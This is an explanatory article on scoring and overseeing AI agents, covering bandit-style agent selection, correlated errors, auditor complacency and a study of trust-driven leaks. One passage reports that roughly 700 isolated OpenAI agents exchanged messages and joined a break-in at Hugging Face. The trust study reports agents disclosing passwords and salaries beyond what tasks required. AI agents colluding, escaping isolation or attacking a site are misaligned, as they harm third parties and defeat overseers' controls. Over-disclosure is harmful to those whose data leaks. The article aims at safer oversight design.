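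If the owner always chooses the agent with the higher mean, the office agent gets the next refund and probably succeeds again. The rival gets no work, so its mean stays at 0.33. The chance that the office agent's mean ever falls that low is about one in a thousand, so one unlucky refund has almost certainly shut out an equally good agent permanently.

This doesn't reduce accuracy while the two agents are equally good. But if the rival's true reliability were 0.98, the owner would get eight more mistakes in every 100 refunds without finding out. Ranking by the 5% lower bound makes the problem worse, because the rival's bound after one failure is only 0.03.

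A standard solution is Thompson sampling. For each task, the program draws one random value from each agent's Beta curve and chooses the agent with the higher draw. An agent with little evidence has a wide curve, so it sometimes wins. With one failure on the rival's record, its chance of getting the next refund is the average of (1 − p)² over the office agent's curve:

| Office agent's record | Its mean | Rival's chance of the next refund |
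|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 correct | 0.67 | 16.7% |
| 18 of 20 correct | 0.86 | 2.4% |
| 90 of 100 correct | 0.89 | 1.3% |
| Very long, 90% correct | 0.90 | 1.0% |

The rival's chance never reaches zero, so it will eventually get another trial. If it does well, its curve moves up and it gets more work.

Random trials also give work to unreliable agents. If the rival's true reliability is 0.50, each refund it handles instead of the office agent adds 0.4 mistakes on average, or $40 if a mistake costs $100. The owner can avoid most of that loss by paying $2 to review each trial refund. Random trials make less sense for actions such as deleting a database, where a single failure is unacceptable.

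Kamvar and colleagues addressed a similar loop in their simulations by reserving 10% of choices for peers with a score of zero. This also creates second chances, but the reserved share stays the same however much evidence accumulates. For language-model agents, the case for this mechanism still rests mainly on calculations like these.

### Agents that fail together

An assessor may feel safer with ten favourable reports than with one. But if the reports come from agents built on the same model, they may all miss the same problem. When every pair of reports has the same correlation, the number of independent reports that would carry as much information is

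effective number = number of reports ÷ (1 + (number of reports − 1) × correlation)

| Correlation | 10 reports are worth | 100 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between reports is 0.5, even a million of them carry no more information than two independent reports. An ordinary Beta score based on them would still show almost no uncertainty.

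The same problem affects second reviews. If two reviewing agents each miss 20% of bad refunds, independent reviewers would both miss 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the figure is

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

so three times as many bad refunds get through.

An owner can estimate the correlation between two agents' errors from audited work. Suppose both agents process the same 1,000 refunds and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about ten refunds. If they are both wrong on 55, the correlation is (0.055 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.5.

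Yu and colleagues measured what happens when the shared cause is wrong information. They built groups of agents from three Qwen models and organised them in six ways, including voting, debate and a chain. The agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. Factual errors in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the errors, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

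Even the most accurate of the three models lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the errors. In one group of agents that used a smaller model and were connected in a mesh, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. Each group used a single model, so the experiment didn't test whether mixing models would have helped.

Agents can also influence each other's conduct. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged messages, so an assessor could not treat their conduct as 1,200 independent observations.

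Tomašev and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models, or on similar safety training, could make failures cascade through whole markets. This is plausible but has not been demonstrated, since experiments on small groups don't show how a market would behave.

MiniRep counts copies of one model only once when it measures agreement, which removes the most obvious duplication. Using different models may also help, but they can still rely on the same false document. A second refund reviewer should therefore check the bank's records directly instead of reading the first reviewer's summary.

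### How a high score hides mistakes

A rising score gives the owner a reason to check less, and fewer checks can make the score rise further. Suppose the office agent gets 90% of refunds right throughout. The owner catches every mistake in the refunds checked but counts unchecked refunds as correct. Each month, the owner checks 5% of refunds for every percentage point of the previous month's apparent error rate:

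| Month | Share checked | Mistakes found per 100 refunds | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 98.75% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.6 | 99.4% |

The agent hasn't improved. The owner can fix the arithmetic by scoring only the refunds that someone checked, but this doesn't help if the reviewers pay less attention.

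*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, reports that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices were susceptible, and simple practice didn't overcome the problem. Much of this research came from settings such as aviation, so the size of the effect may differ for people who review software agents. But in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, nearly a third of practitioners described a similar habit.

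More approval requests may not help. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people who get too many requests may start approving them automatically. They suggest letting routine work proceed and asking for a written justification when the system is uncertain. But an agent can be confidently wrong, so the owner also needs checks that don't depend on the agent's confidence.

A fixed minimum rate of random audits keeps producing evidence about an agent however high its trust score rises. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a month and the owner always audits at least 10% of them, the owner will have at least 100 audited refunds each month. With a true success rate of 90%, those audits would usually estimate the rate to within about six percentage points, provided the auditors catch every mistake.

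Planted mistakes can show how well a reviewer catches real ones. Suppose the owner mixes 40 false refunds into 100 real ones, and the reviewer finds 20 of the planted mistakes and five mistakes among the real refunds. The reviewer is catching about half, so the real refunds probably contain about ten mistakes. With only 40 planted mistakes, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, which would mean between about 8 and 14 real mistakes. The software must remove the planted refunds before any money moves.

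### Agents that trust each other too much

Language models can also become less careful with a party they trust. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied conversations in which one agent held private information, such as salaries or a warehouse password, and another asked for help with a task. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high. Across 19 scenarios, four models and three software frameworks, they collected 1,488 conversations and recorded how often the first agent disclosed more than the task required. These are the rates in their main framework:

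| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The pattern is clear, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret because some disclosures may have been reasonable. Xu and colleagues describe their strict measure, which counts any sensitive disclosure, as an upper bound. In one scenario, the warehouse is on fire and the manager, who can't move the gold alone, has to decide whether to give an employee the password. Telling the manager that the employee is very trustworthy makes sharing it more sensible.

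The agents also had no record on which to base their trust, because their instructions set how much to trust the other party. The study therefore shows that such instructions affect disclosure, not that an earned reputation has the same effect. Xu and colleagues also claim that trust improves task success, but the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to its disclosure rates, so they aren't separate evidence of a benefit.

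Two defences reduced the disclosure of sensitive information at high trust. Splitting the information among several agents lowered Llama-3-8B's disclosure rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent to supervise the conversation lowered it to 36%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 50% to 39% with splitting and to 40% with a guardian. At low trust, splitting raised both models' rates, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the extra messages it requires.

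Even with these defences, agents disclosed too much in more than a third of the high-trust conversations. It would be safer to limit the data before it reaches an agent. If an agent needs the total payroll for a budget, the database can return only that total, however much the two agents trust each other.
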